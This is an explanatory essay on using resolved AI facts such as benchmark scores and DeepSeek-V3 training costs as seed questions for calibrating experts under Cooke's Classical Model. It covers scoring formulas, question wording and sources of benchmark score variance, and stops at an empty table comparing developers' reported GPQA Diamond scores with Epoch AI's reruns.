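# Using Resolved AI Facts as Seed Questions in Expert Elicitation

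## What seed questions do in an expert elicitation

Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for asking specialists to estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure, and to say how sure they are. Risk analysts have used it to estimate ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise, volcanic hazard and the burden of food-borne disease. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), to estimate quantities such as the year in which machines could do most human work and how much an AI system would help someone write malicious software. For each quantity, an expert usually gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their uncertainty. This means the expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 5% chance of being above the third.

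Nobody can check an expert's claim about 2040 until 2040, but seed questions offer an indirect check in the meantime. A seed question is one whose answer the organisers know, or will soon learn, and the experts do not. The experts answer seed questions in the same form as the target questions, which are the ones the elicitation is meant to answer, and the organisers count how often the true answers fall inside the experts' ranges. For example, in *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019), cybersecurity specialists gave a median and a range for the number of new ransomware types over the previous year. If an expert's ranges miss most of the true answers, the organisers have reason to discount that expert's ranges on the target questions. This assumes that performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the targets, as Hanea and Nane (2021) openly state in *An In-Depth Perspective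 on the Classical Model*.

### From percentiles to a calibration score

The best-known method for turning seed answers into weights is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology set out in a 1991 book. Cooke (2016) restates it step by step in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

The three percentiles cut the range of possible values into four bins: below the 5th percentile, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. For an expert who states uncertainty well, the answers should land in these bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers take the recorded answer to each of M seeds (the technical literature calls it the realization), note its bin, and compute the share of answers in each. This gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The gap between s and p is the relative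 information, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds zero. The divergence is zero when the shares match the probabilities, and it grows as they move further apart. If the recorded answers fall into the bins independently with probabilities p, the statistic 2M·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to one. The calibration score is the p-value of that hypothesis, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would by chance get a statistic at least as large as the one observed. A score near 1 means that the seeds fit the expert's percentiles well, and a score near 0 means that they fit badly. Cooke stresses that the method uses the language of hypothesis testing only to measure this fit, not to "reject" anybody.

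With ten seeds, the formula gives the following scores.

| Recorded answers in the four bins | 2M·I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, because a score of 1 requires exactly 5% of the answers to fall in each 5% bin, which takes at least twenty seeds. An expert whose 90% ranges contain all ten answers scores lower than one for whom one answer falls below its range and another above, since 90% ranges should sometimes miss.

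Hanea and Nane build an example from two of these rows. Their second expert has shares of (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) and scores 0.83. Their first expert gives the same 5th and 95th percentiles as the second on every question and differs only in four medians, each of which equals the recorded answer. An answer equal to the median counts as lying below it, so the first expert's shares become (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and the score drops to 0.39. By any ordinary standard the first expert did better, because four of the medians were exactly right. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that a gap of 0.44 does not show one to be much better than the other. They advise treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good, and drawing strong conclusions only from scores below it. They also caution that with ten seeds the true distribution of the statistic is still quite far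 from the chi-square distribution used to calculate the p-value.

### From scores to weights

Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave enormous ranges of the right frequency, so the Classical Model adds an information score, a measure of how concentrated the expert's distributions are. For each question the analyst fixes an intrinsic range, the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the recorded answer, widened by 10% at each end. The expert's probability spreads evenly within each bin, and the score compares the result with a flat distribution over the whole range:

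Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the fraction of the intrinsic range that bin k covers. The expert's information score is the average over all seeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. A wider range can also score high. Hanea and Nane show that 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, because almost half the probability lies between 15 and 17. They suggest measuring against a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale when the experts' values for a question span more than four orders of magnitude, which will matter for AI quantities that grow tenfold in a few years.

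The unnormalised weight of an expert is the product of the two scores, provided the calibration score reaches a cut-off α, and zero otherwise:

w = calibration × information, if calibration ≥ α

The final answer to each target question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The organisers can score this average on the seeds as if it were another expert. They try each possible cut-off and keep the one whose average has the highest product of calibration and information. The theoretical reason for a cut-off is that it makes stating true beliefs the only way for an expert to maximise his or her long-run expected score.

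Calibration dominates the product because it varies by orders of magnitude as answers shift between bins, whereas information changes slowly. For example, an expert with a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55 would receive more than 99% of the weight when paired with an expert who scored 0.002 and 1.2, despite giving much wider ranges. With equal information scores, Hanea and Nane's two well-calibrated experts would receive 68% and 32% of the weight, although Hanea and Nane warn that such a small difference in calibration means little.

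An expert with zero weight can still contribute to the result, because every expert's percentiles help to set the intrinsic ranges. In an elicitation on ice sheets that Hanea and Nane describe, the best combination gave weight to only two experts, yet removing one zero-weight expert from the panel cut the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

### How well the weighting works

Experts often give poorly calibrated percentiles. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in professional studies from before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Combining experts' judgments helps a great deal. Across 74 studies and three ways of combining, only 6.7% of the combinations scored below 0.05. Hanea and Nane also compared optimised performance weights with equal weights in the 63 studies with at least ten seeds. The performance-weighted combination was clearly better calibrated in 51%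 of these studies and the equal-weighted one in 8%, while the two were too close to separate in the other 41%. Performance weights also gave more concentrated distributions in the great majority of studies.

This comparison favors the method because the same seeds were used to set the weights and to test the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises that objection to an earlier comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, and adds that the measure of performance was itself the product of calibration and information. Researchers can avoid reusing seeds by setting the weights on some and testing them on others. Hanea and Nane cite published studies of this kind that confirm the advantage. There is also separate evidence that seeds detect real knowledge. In an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens at a technical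 training institution, teachers did significantly better than students on both scores when answering technical questions.

Seeds may also fail to be independent. According to Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, they often share a driver, such as the same indicator in several regions or years. If that driver surprises everyone, the recorded answers shift together into the same bins, and a calibrated expert can earn a very low score because of a single anomaly. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts at a nominal 5% level. In three social-science studies, Calleo's baseline estimates show 18 to 21 seeds providing only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more seeds of the same kind does not solve the problem, because if every pair has an underlying correlation of at least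 0.25, no number of seeds can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

Cooke instead treats independence as a quality the organisers want in an expert. They seek people who would not need to widen their ranges after seeing the first few answers. This is a fair demand when errors come from habitual overconfidence, but a harsh one when a single event has moved all the answers. AI facts are prone to this problem. Ten benchmark results from one year of unusually fast progress could all land above the experts' 95th percentiles, and the score would treat them as ten independent errors even though they shared one cause.

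### Types of seed and rules for writing them

Seed questions differ in subject and timing. A domain seed comes from the same subject as the target questions, and an adjacent seed comes from a related subject. A prediction concerns something that has not yet happened or that no source has yet published, while a retrodiction concerns the past. Hanea and Nane rank the four combinations of subject and timing.

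| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

Hanea and Nane's example of a domain prediction is an elicitation in November 2019 about unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030. The seeds are the percentages from 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization will publish the following month. Because no expert can have read these figures yet, a question about them can be scored as a prediction even though they describe the past. The line between domain and adjacent seeds is less firm. Unpublished figures on Salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces are domain seeds if the targets concern the same provinces, but Hanea and Nane would count them as adjacent if the targets concern the whole country.

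*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) also prefers predictions to retrodictions, but in practice organisers often settle for retrodictions. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator based the seed questions on past changes in food prices, while the target questions were about future changes, so the seeds were retrodictions close to the domain.

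Hanea and Nane also say that seed questions should take exactly the same format as the target questions, because skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which people who did well at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. For the same reason, they say an elicitation should not mix quantities on a continuous scale with yes-or-no events.

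A seed question should let experts reason their way to an informative range for the answer, rather than test whether they remember it. The best seed questions therefore combine several uncertainties, as the target questions do. For example, a question about the total computing power in one company's data centres makes an expert think about how many chips the company has bought, which types they are, and how many it has installed. The set should be diverse, which reduces the shared surprises that worry Calleo, and it should balance the disciplines when the target questions involve more than one.

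One or two specialists should help to find and word the seed questions, and must then stay off the panel. The briefing material must not contain the answers. Elicitations traditionally use eight to ten seeds, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for an elicitation with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of a day or more. They say these numbers come from experience, since nobody has properly studied how fatigue affects experts' answers.

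### Where resolved AI facts fit

A resolved AI fact is a figure or date about AI that is already on record, such as a model's test score, its release date or the price of using it. Most of these facts are stated in a few technical terms. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of a word, and companies commonly price their models per million tokens. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to build a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step.

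Resolved AI facts count as retrodictions in Hanea and Nane's table. Hanea and Nane rate retrodictions "reasonably desirable" when they share the targets' subject and treat them as a last resort when they do not. Whether a fact shares the targets' subject depends on the expertise the targets require. Past benchmark scores could serve as domain seeds for a panel on future benchmark scores, but they would be adjacent at best for a panel on the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

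The main weakness of resolved AI facts as seed questions is that they are public. Hanea and Nane's typical retrodiction comes from an unreleased official report, whereas an expert can look up a model's release date in seconds, and the people closest to the field may remember it. Remembering the answer inflates both scores, since the expert can give a very narrow range and still be right. Hanea and Nane advise that in a remote elicitation with retrodictive seeds, each expert should answer the seeds live with the facilitator, by video call if necessary, and complete the target questions alone afterwards. This precaution seems almost essential for AI facts, but it only prevents experts from looking up answers they don't remember, so the choice of fact also matters. A recorded answer may also be wrong or open to revision, which can put it in the wrong bin.

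Organisers who can wait for results have a better option, which is to use questions about future events as seeds. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs a standing panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) includes questions about near-term progress on the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation group. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Such questions can serve as prediction seeds once METR publishes the relevant results.

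### Calibration questions in AI elicitations so far

AI elicitations have mostly chosen their experts by credentials and then treated them alike. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 participants, a person qualified with two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Such credentials show that people know a subject, but not that they are skilled at stating uncertainty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) acknowledges that its respondents have no unusual forecasting skill that the survey's organisers know of. It also notes that answers to many questions differ so widely that only a limited number can be close to the truth.

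Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) made an early attempt to measure the skill directly in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and analysed the answers of 157 experts. Their main questions were about when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The researchers wanted to gauge each respondent's forecasting skill before analysing these answers, so they included four calibration questions about milestones that might come within three years. Two concerned self-driving cars, with deadlines at the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. A third concerned DeepMind. The fourth depended on where the survey was held, and was either whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2 or whether faked videos would play a part in the coming American elections.

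Some of these questions had no answer yet when Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote up the results, so they used a cruder test. They considered a forecast flawed if it gave a milestone a probability of 0% or 100%, unless the expert had inside information. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave such a probability at least once. The researchers then added whether an expert had done so as a variable in a statistical model of the main forecasts. For the most demanding scenario, a single broadly capable system that can do 99% of human tasks, this raised the share of variation in forecast width that the model explained from about 6% to 11%. The results for the other scenarios were harder to interpret, and the researchers called the results inconclusive.

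The survey shows that careless certainty is common among AI specialists, which is a good reason to test for it. However, its four questions are inadequate as seeds, partly because they are too few for a useful calibration score. Respondents also gave the probability of an event on these questions but dates at 10%, 50% and 90% probability on the target questions, which is the kind of mismatch Hanea and Nane warn against. Finally, the researchers didn't use the answers to weight respondents.

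Calibration questions have a still smaller role in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Its experts estimate, among other things, how likely a criminal group is to succeed at one step of a cyberattack with the help of an AI model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty. Domain experts may have little practice with probabilities, so the organisers offer "simple calibration exercises" and forecasting advice as training. They later combine the estimates by repeated random sampling, with each expert equally likely to supply a sample, so all experts have equal weight. Murray and colleagues did run one test with known answers. They falsified three of twelve probability estimates, along with the rationales for those three, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This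 shows that a competent reviewer can notice implausible numbers, but it doesn't measure how wide that reviewer's own ranges should be.

A larger body of resolved answers comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, which included 169 domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with proven forecasting records). By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had performed about equally well overall. The questions covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They are in effect prediction seeds, but they took three years to resolve, too long to be used for weighting answers in the original tournament. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute describes the link between short-run and medium-run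 accuracy as unsettled, and it hopes to learn more when questions about 2030 resolve.

No published elicitation of human experts on AI appears to have used the full Classical Model, with seed questions, calibration and information scores, and weights based on those scores. The closest human case is the supply-chain study that included a question about ransomware, but its subject is cybersecurity. One likely reason is that experts' time is scarce. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes people who know both AI and a field such as biology or cybersecurity as even rarer than ordinary domain experts. An organiser who has struggled to recruit six such people may hesitate to ask them for fifteen more answers and then give some of the experts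 no weight.

Researchers have also scored seed answers from language models acting as the experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke-style weights to a group of models and finds the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. The weights helped most when a model was reliable in one subject and poor in another. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used resolved AI facts. They hid the score of one AI agent on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a panel of language models the scores of the others, and asked for an estimate with a plausible range. The two leading models' panels came within about 4.5 to 6 percentage points of the true score on average. However, the ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark,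 a fault that only questions with known answers could have exposed. Its severity is harder to judge because the panel gave plausible ranges without a stated probability, and a calibration score needs percentiles.

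## Writing an AI fact as a question with one answer

The Classical Model places each recorded answer in one of an expert's four bins, so every seed question needs an answer that is a single number. Many published AI figures that look like single numbers are ranges, or several quantities that share a name. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, distinguish uncertainty, which is removed by observation, from ambiguity, which is removed by agreeing on what words mean. The organisers have to resolve the ambiguity before the experts see the questions.

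### Four sources of answer uncertainty

A "known" AI figure may not be a single number because its measurement has sampling noise, it was estimated from indirect evidence, its definition allows several values, or it was later revised.

Benchmark scores carry sampling noise because a test contains a limited number of questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of 4,326 short factual questions correctly. The standard error for a share p of n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.74 percentage points here. The 90% range extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, from 37.0% to 39.4%. With only 200 questions, it would run from about 33% to 44%. These ranges describe how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, so a seed that asks only for the score in one particular run has no sampling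 noise.

When companies keep a figure secret, outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, gives GPT-4's training compute as an example of an estimate based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training. Epoch AI typically labels such estimates "Speculative", meaning that the 90% range runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate. Even the label "Confident" allows for an error of a factor of three.

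Some exact figures can be defined in more than one way. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A question about "the number of parameters" therefore has two defensible answers, one about 18 times the other.

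The estimated cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, changed when the company published more data. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper did not mention the compute used, as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out at the time in *DeepSeek Debates*. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated from the published training settings that the additional training cost about $1 million, but warned that one assumed setting could make this twice the true figure. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours and then about 80 hours, and that preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $0.29 million at $2 per GPU-hour. An organiser who had recorded $1 million would have been wrong by more than a factor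 of three. Benchmark scores can change too, as the correction of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath showed.

Careful wording can settle the definition, and naming a data vintage keeps later revisions from changing the recorded answer. Sampling noise and estimation error usually remain, and the organisers have to record them as a range.

### The seed record

For each seed, the organisers should keep a record from which a stranger could find the same answer.

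| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | What the figure counts, and its unit written out in full |
| Exact model or population | The model's name and version, or the group of people, companies or chips |
| Who measured it | The organisation behind the figure, and whether it measured or estimated |
| Source page | The page that carries the figure, with a saved copy |
| Vintage | The version or date of that page |
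| Tie-break rule | Which value counts if sources disagree or the page gives several |
| Answer uncertainty | A 90% range around the recorded answer |

The unit should have its own field. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which covers automated fact-checking of research reports, includes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours to train. The correct figure is 2.788 million, a thousandth of that. DeepSeek gives it as 2788K in a table and 2.788M in the text, and the error may come from mixing the two. The AI model that checked the statement caught this error but wrongly described the $5.6 million training cost as a community estimate missing from DeepSeek's paper, which does state it. Organisers should therefore copy each figure from the original page, even when a fact-check is available.

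The date of the data version matters for definitions as well as numbers. In June 2024, Epoch AI redefined its confidence labels as 90% ranges, according to its *Changelog*. A label copied before then may have meant something else.

A second person should also look for the answer, using only the text of the question. Wei and colleagues kept a question in their benchmark only if two people independently gave the same answer. They then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and found that about 3% were still faulty. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed, for instance on when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. A tie-break rule is meant for such disagreements. If seed questions had the same fault rate, a set of fifteen would have a 37% chance of containing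 at least one faulty question.

Cooke and Goossens add that, if possible, the analyst should not know the recorded answers during the elicitation. The organisers can do this by keeping the records separate from the question sheet.

### Asking about the world or about a source

An organiser can ask "What is the value?" or "What did source S report on date D?" The first question tests what an expert understands about the subject, but it may not have a firm answer. The second has an exact answer but partly tests familiarity with S, since an expert who has read S may remember the number. An expert who distrusts S has to estimate S's errors as well as the quantity itself.

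Elicitations outside AI use both questions that name a source and questions that don't. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) asked experts what proportion of its vegetables the most import-dependent world region had imported in 2010. It also asked for the 2012 rate of laboratory-confirmed campylobacteriosis, a bacterial infection, in the European Union "as reported in EFSA's [European Food Safety Authority's] annual report". The source matters in the second question because the number of confirmed cases depends on which cases the authorities detect and count.

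The world wording is better when the answer uncertainty is small compared with the ranges that experts are likely to give. GPT-4o's score on 4,326 questions meets this condition because few experts would give a range as narrow as two or three percentage points without having seen the result. The source wording is better for the training compute of GPT-4, because only estimates exist and they could be wrong by a factor of 31. The source wording also suits a panel whose target questions will be settled by figures from S. It works best when S has not yet published the figure, and it is a poor choice when some panellists work for S or read it every week and the others do not.

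Cooke and Goossens advise against naming a seed's data source during the elicitation, because specialists in a small field tend to know the current experiments. The organisers keep the researcher's name and institute for later review. For AI facts, this suggests a compromise in which the question gives the source's definition and date but not its name. For example, the organisers could describe 4,326 short factual questions, each selected because at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, and ask what percentage GPT-4o answered correctly in 2024. An expert can reason from that description without having read the paper.

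### A worked example: what DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

DeepSeek counts 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pre-training, the main stage, in which V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. It adds 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for post-training, which adapts the model to users' preferences. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek multiplies it by an assumed rental price:

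2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5.576 million

The company says this excludes earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI compared the hours with the model's size and training data and found them plausible, or even a little high. The price of $2 an hour is less reliable, because DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster and may never have paid that rate.

"What did DeepSeek-V3 cost to train?" could therefore mean at least three things.

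| Wording | Answer | Answer uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| What total cost did DeepSeek give for V3's official training in its technical report, version of 18 February 2025? | $5.576 million | None |
| What would the GPU-hours of V3's official training have cost at market rental prices around the end of 2024? | About $5.9 million | $3.8–9.2 million (90% range) |
| How much did DeepSeek spend on computing to develop V3, including earlier research and experiments? | Perhaps $25–58 million | Too poorly known for a 90% range |

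The market-price answer needs a distribution for the price of a GPU-hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the costs of other companies' models by assuming a log-normal distribution with a 10th percentile of $1.50 and a 90th percentile of $3.00. This implies a median of $2.12 and a 90% range of $1.36 to $3.31, which the organiser multiplies by V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) implies a lower price. It uses a general formula to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to DeepSeek's count, but a cost of only $2.9 million. That is $1.16 an hour, at which V3's actual hours would cost $3.2 million. An organiser who finds that price credible should lower the bottom of the range.

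The estimate for all research is much less reliable. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development spending on computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, $5.576 million for the final run implies a total of between $25 million and $58 million. But DeepSeek is not one of the three companies, and the shares have wide margins of error. It is also unclear which research to count toward V3, because DeepSeek had already tested two of V3's main design features in its predecessor, V2, and used a model from the R1 series to help train V3. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, but this covers all the company's equipment, including chips used to run models for customers and to serve the hedge fund from which DeepSeek grew.

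If the panel does not need a sum in dollars, the organiser can avoid the price problem by asking for GPU-hours or elapsed time. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training an open language model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The 56 days include evaluations and delays from an unstable cluster, whereas DeepSeek counts the hours of its training stages. The two dollar figures are therefore not directly comparable, although both assume the same price.

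For the source wording, the finished record looks like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What total cost did DeepSeek give for V3's official training in its technical report, version of 18 February 2025? |
| Recorded answer | 5.576 |
| Quantity and unit | Cost of chip time for pre-training, context extension and post-training, in millions of US dollars |
| Exact model or population | DeepSeek-V3, excluding R1 and earlier research and experiments |
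| Who measured it | DeepSeek, which counted the GPU-hours and assumed $2 for each |
| Source page | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, table of training costs in the introduction |
| Vintage | Version of 18 February 2025 |
| Tie-break rule | Use the total, not the $5.328 million for pre-training alone; ignore later versions and press reports |
| Answer uncertainty | None for this wording; $3.8–9.2 million if the question asks for the market price |

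This question would still make a poor seed for most AI panels, because the cost of V3 was headline news in January 2025 and many specialists will simply remember it. A less famous figure, such as the 56 days for Olmo 3, would be a better test of how they handle uncertainty.

### The dry run

Before the panel meets, two specialists who will not sit on it should answer the draft questions. Hanea and Nane consider such a dry run essential for reducing ambiguity, which they expect in almost any first draft. Each specialist works alone, estimates the same percentiles that the panel will, and writes a sentence on how they interpret each question. They also note how long the answers took and whether the background information helped.

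The organisers then compare the sentences as well as the numbers. Suppose the draft asks what DeepSeek-V3 cost to train, and one specialist gives a range of $4–8 million and the other $30–90 million. If both meant the final training run, they disagree about its cost, and the organisers can keep the question. If one of them included earlier experiments, the organisers must rewrite it.

*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* lists four linguistic problems to look for, and all four occur in AI questions. "Leading model" is vague, "price" depends on the context, "parameters" has two meanings for a model like V3, and "training cost" leaves out too much detail. Slight rephrasing can shift numerical answers by 4 to 15%. A shift that size hardly matters for an estimate of GPT-4's compute, but a 10% shift in an estimate of GPT-4o's score is almost four percentage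 points, about three times the margin from sampling noise.

When a specialist asks about a missing detail, the organisers can either specify it in the question or tell the experts to treat it as part of their uncertainty. Cooke and Goossens give the example of an expert who is told that clouds cover part of the sky and asks whether they are high or low. The analyst replies that the height is unknown and the expert's range should allow for both. For V3, the corresponding detail is the hourly price of a GPU. A question that fixes the price at $2 tests what experts know about the number of GPU-hours, while one that leaves it open also tests what they know about the rental market. Each version needs its own recorded answer and range, so the organisers must update the record whenever they change the wording.

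## Benchmark scores and the way the test was run

Benchmark scores are convenient seed questions because each one is a single percentage with a date and a model attached, but a score depends on how the evaluator ran the test as well as on what the model can do. Epoch AI reviewed the whole process and found that evaluators set up tests and connect to models in so many ways that any two scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare. Some of these differences are too small to matter for a seed question, but others can move a score by 20 or 30 points.

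### From the question set to the published score

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, is one of the simplest benchmarks. Evaluators all use the same questions but write their own prompts. Some tell the model to think step by step, and others ask only for the final letter. Evaluators also choose the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. The four software packages that Epoch AI compared have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same. Prompts made more difference to older models.

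The scaffold matters far more, but only on agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and an automatic test suite checks each solution. Changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on it by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Evaluators have good reasons to choose different scaffolds, so the same model can have two legitimate scores. Some evaluators give every model the same simple scaffold in order to compare them, and others use a commercial product such as Claude Code to find out the most that current systems can do.

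The limits of the computer an agent works on also affect its score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets tasks that an agent completes through a command line, and it recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares the scores of one Claude model, using one scaffold on the same tasks, under six different hardware limits. Under the strictest limit, the system stopped an attempt as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and under the loosest there was no cap. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest limit (p < 0.01).

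Most of that gain came from the looser limits. Extra resources up to three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the crash rate fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The test had become easier because the agent could now succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps of less than 3 points between agents unless the setups are documented and match.

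Technical trouble can also change the number of tasks behind a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solves. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, instead marks tasks as incorrect if a model could not produce full output, according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

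A benchmark score also depends on the grader. For GPQA Diamond, the grader is usually a short program that looks for the answer letter in a required format. In Epoch AI's tests, a model gets no points for an answer in the wrong format, and one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader. In tau-bench, which tests how well an agent deals with a user, a second model plays the user, and the choice of that model can noticeably affect the score.

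Finally, evaluators reach the model through a programming interface, and different interfaces offer different features. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a gain of 23 points on tau-bench from using its own interface instead of the standard one that OpenAI introduced. MiniMax was reporting on its own product, but OpenAI has also reported a gain from its newer interface, of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified.

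Scores for models that anyone can download can also depend on which company hosts them. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and others rejected requests when too many arrived at once. On one host, gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do, so the results exaggerate how much the host affects carefully checked scores. The hosts were noticeably worse at running a newer model than an established one. A score from the first days after a model's release is therefore riskier to use as the recorded answer to a seed question than one from a few months later.

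### Sampling error

Even a fully documented setup leaves sampling error. For a score of 85% on 198 questions, the standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.0254

or about 2.5 percentage points, so the 90% range extends 4.2 points to each side. A recorded answer of 85% should therefore carry a range of about 81% to 89%, equivalent to between 160 and 177 correct answers.

The range of 81% to 89% is wide enough for the model's average over many reruns, and wider than necessary if the model is consistent. Everyone uses the same 198 questions, so a rerun can differ only where the model answers inconsistently. If the model gets question i right with probability pᵢ, the variance of its score from run to run is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n², which never exceeds p(1 − p) / n, where p is the average of the pᵢ. An organiser with only one run cannot tell how consistent the model is, and the variation in gpt-oss's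 scores under an unchanged setup is a reason to keep the full range.

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. This averages out most of the variation between runs, but the standard errors are still 2 to 3 points because scores also depend on which questions happen to be in the test. The choice of questions matters less in longer tests. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a score of 85% would have a 90% range of 82.4% to 87.6%. That range assumes a fixed scaffold, though, and a different scaffold could move the score by several times as much.

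### Developers' own scores and independent reruns

Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and they have an interest in high ones. Epoch AI checked the reported GPQA Diamond scores of eight models against its own measurements.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
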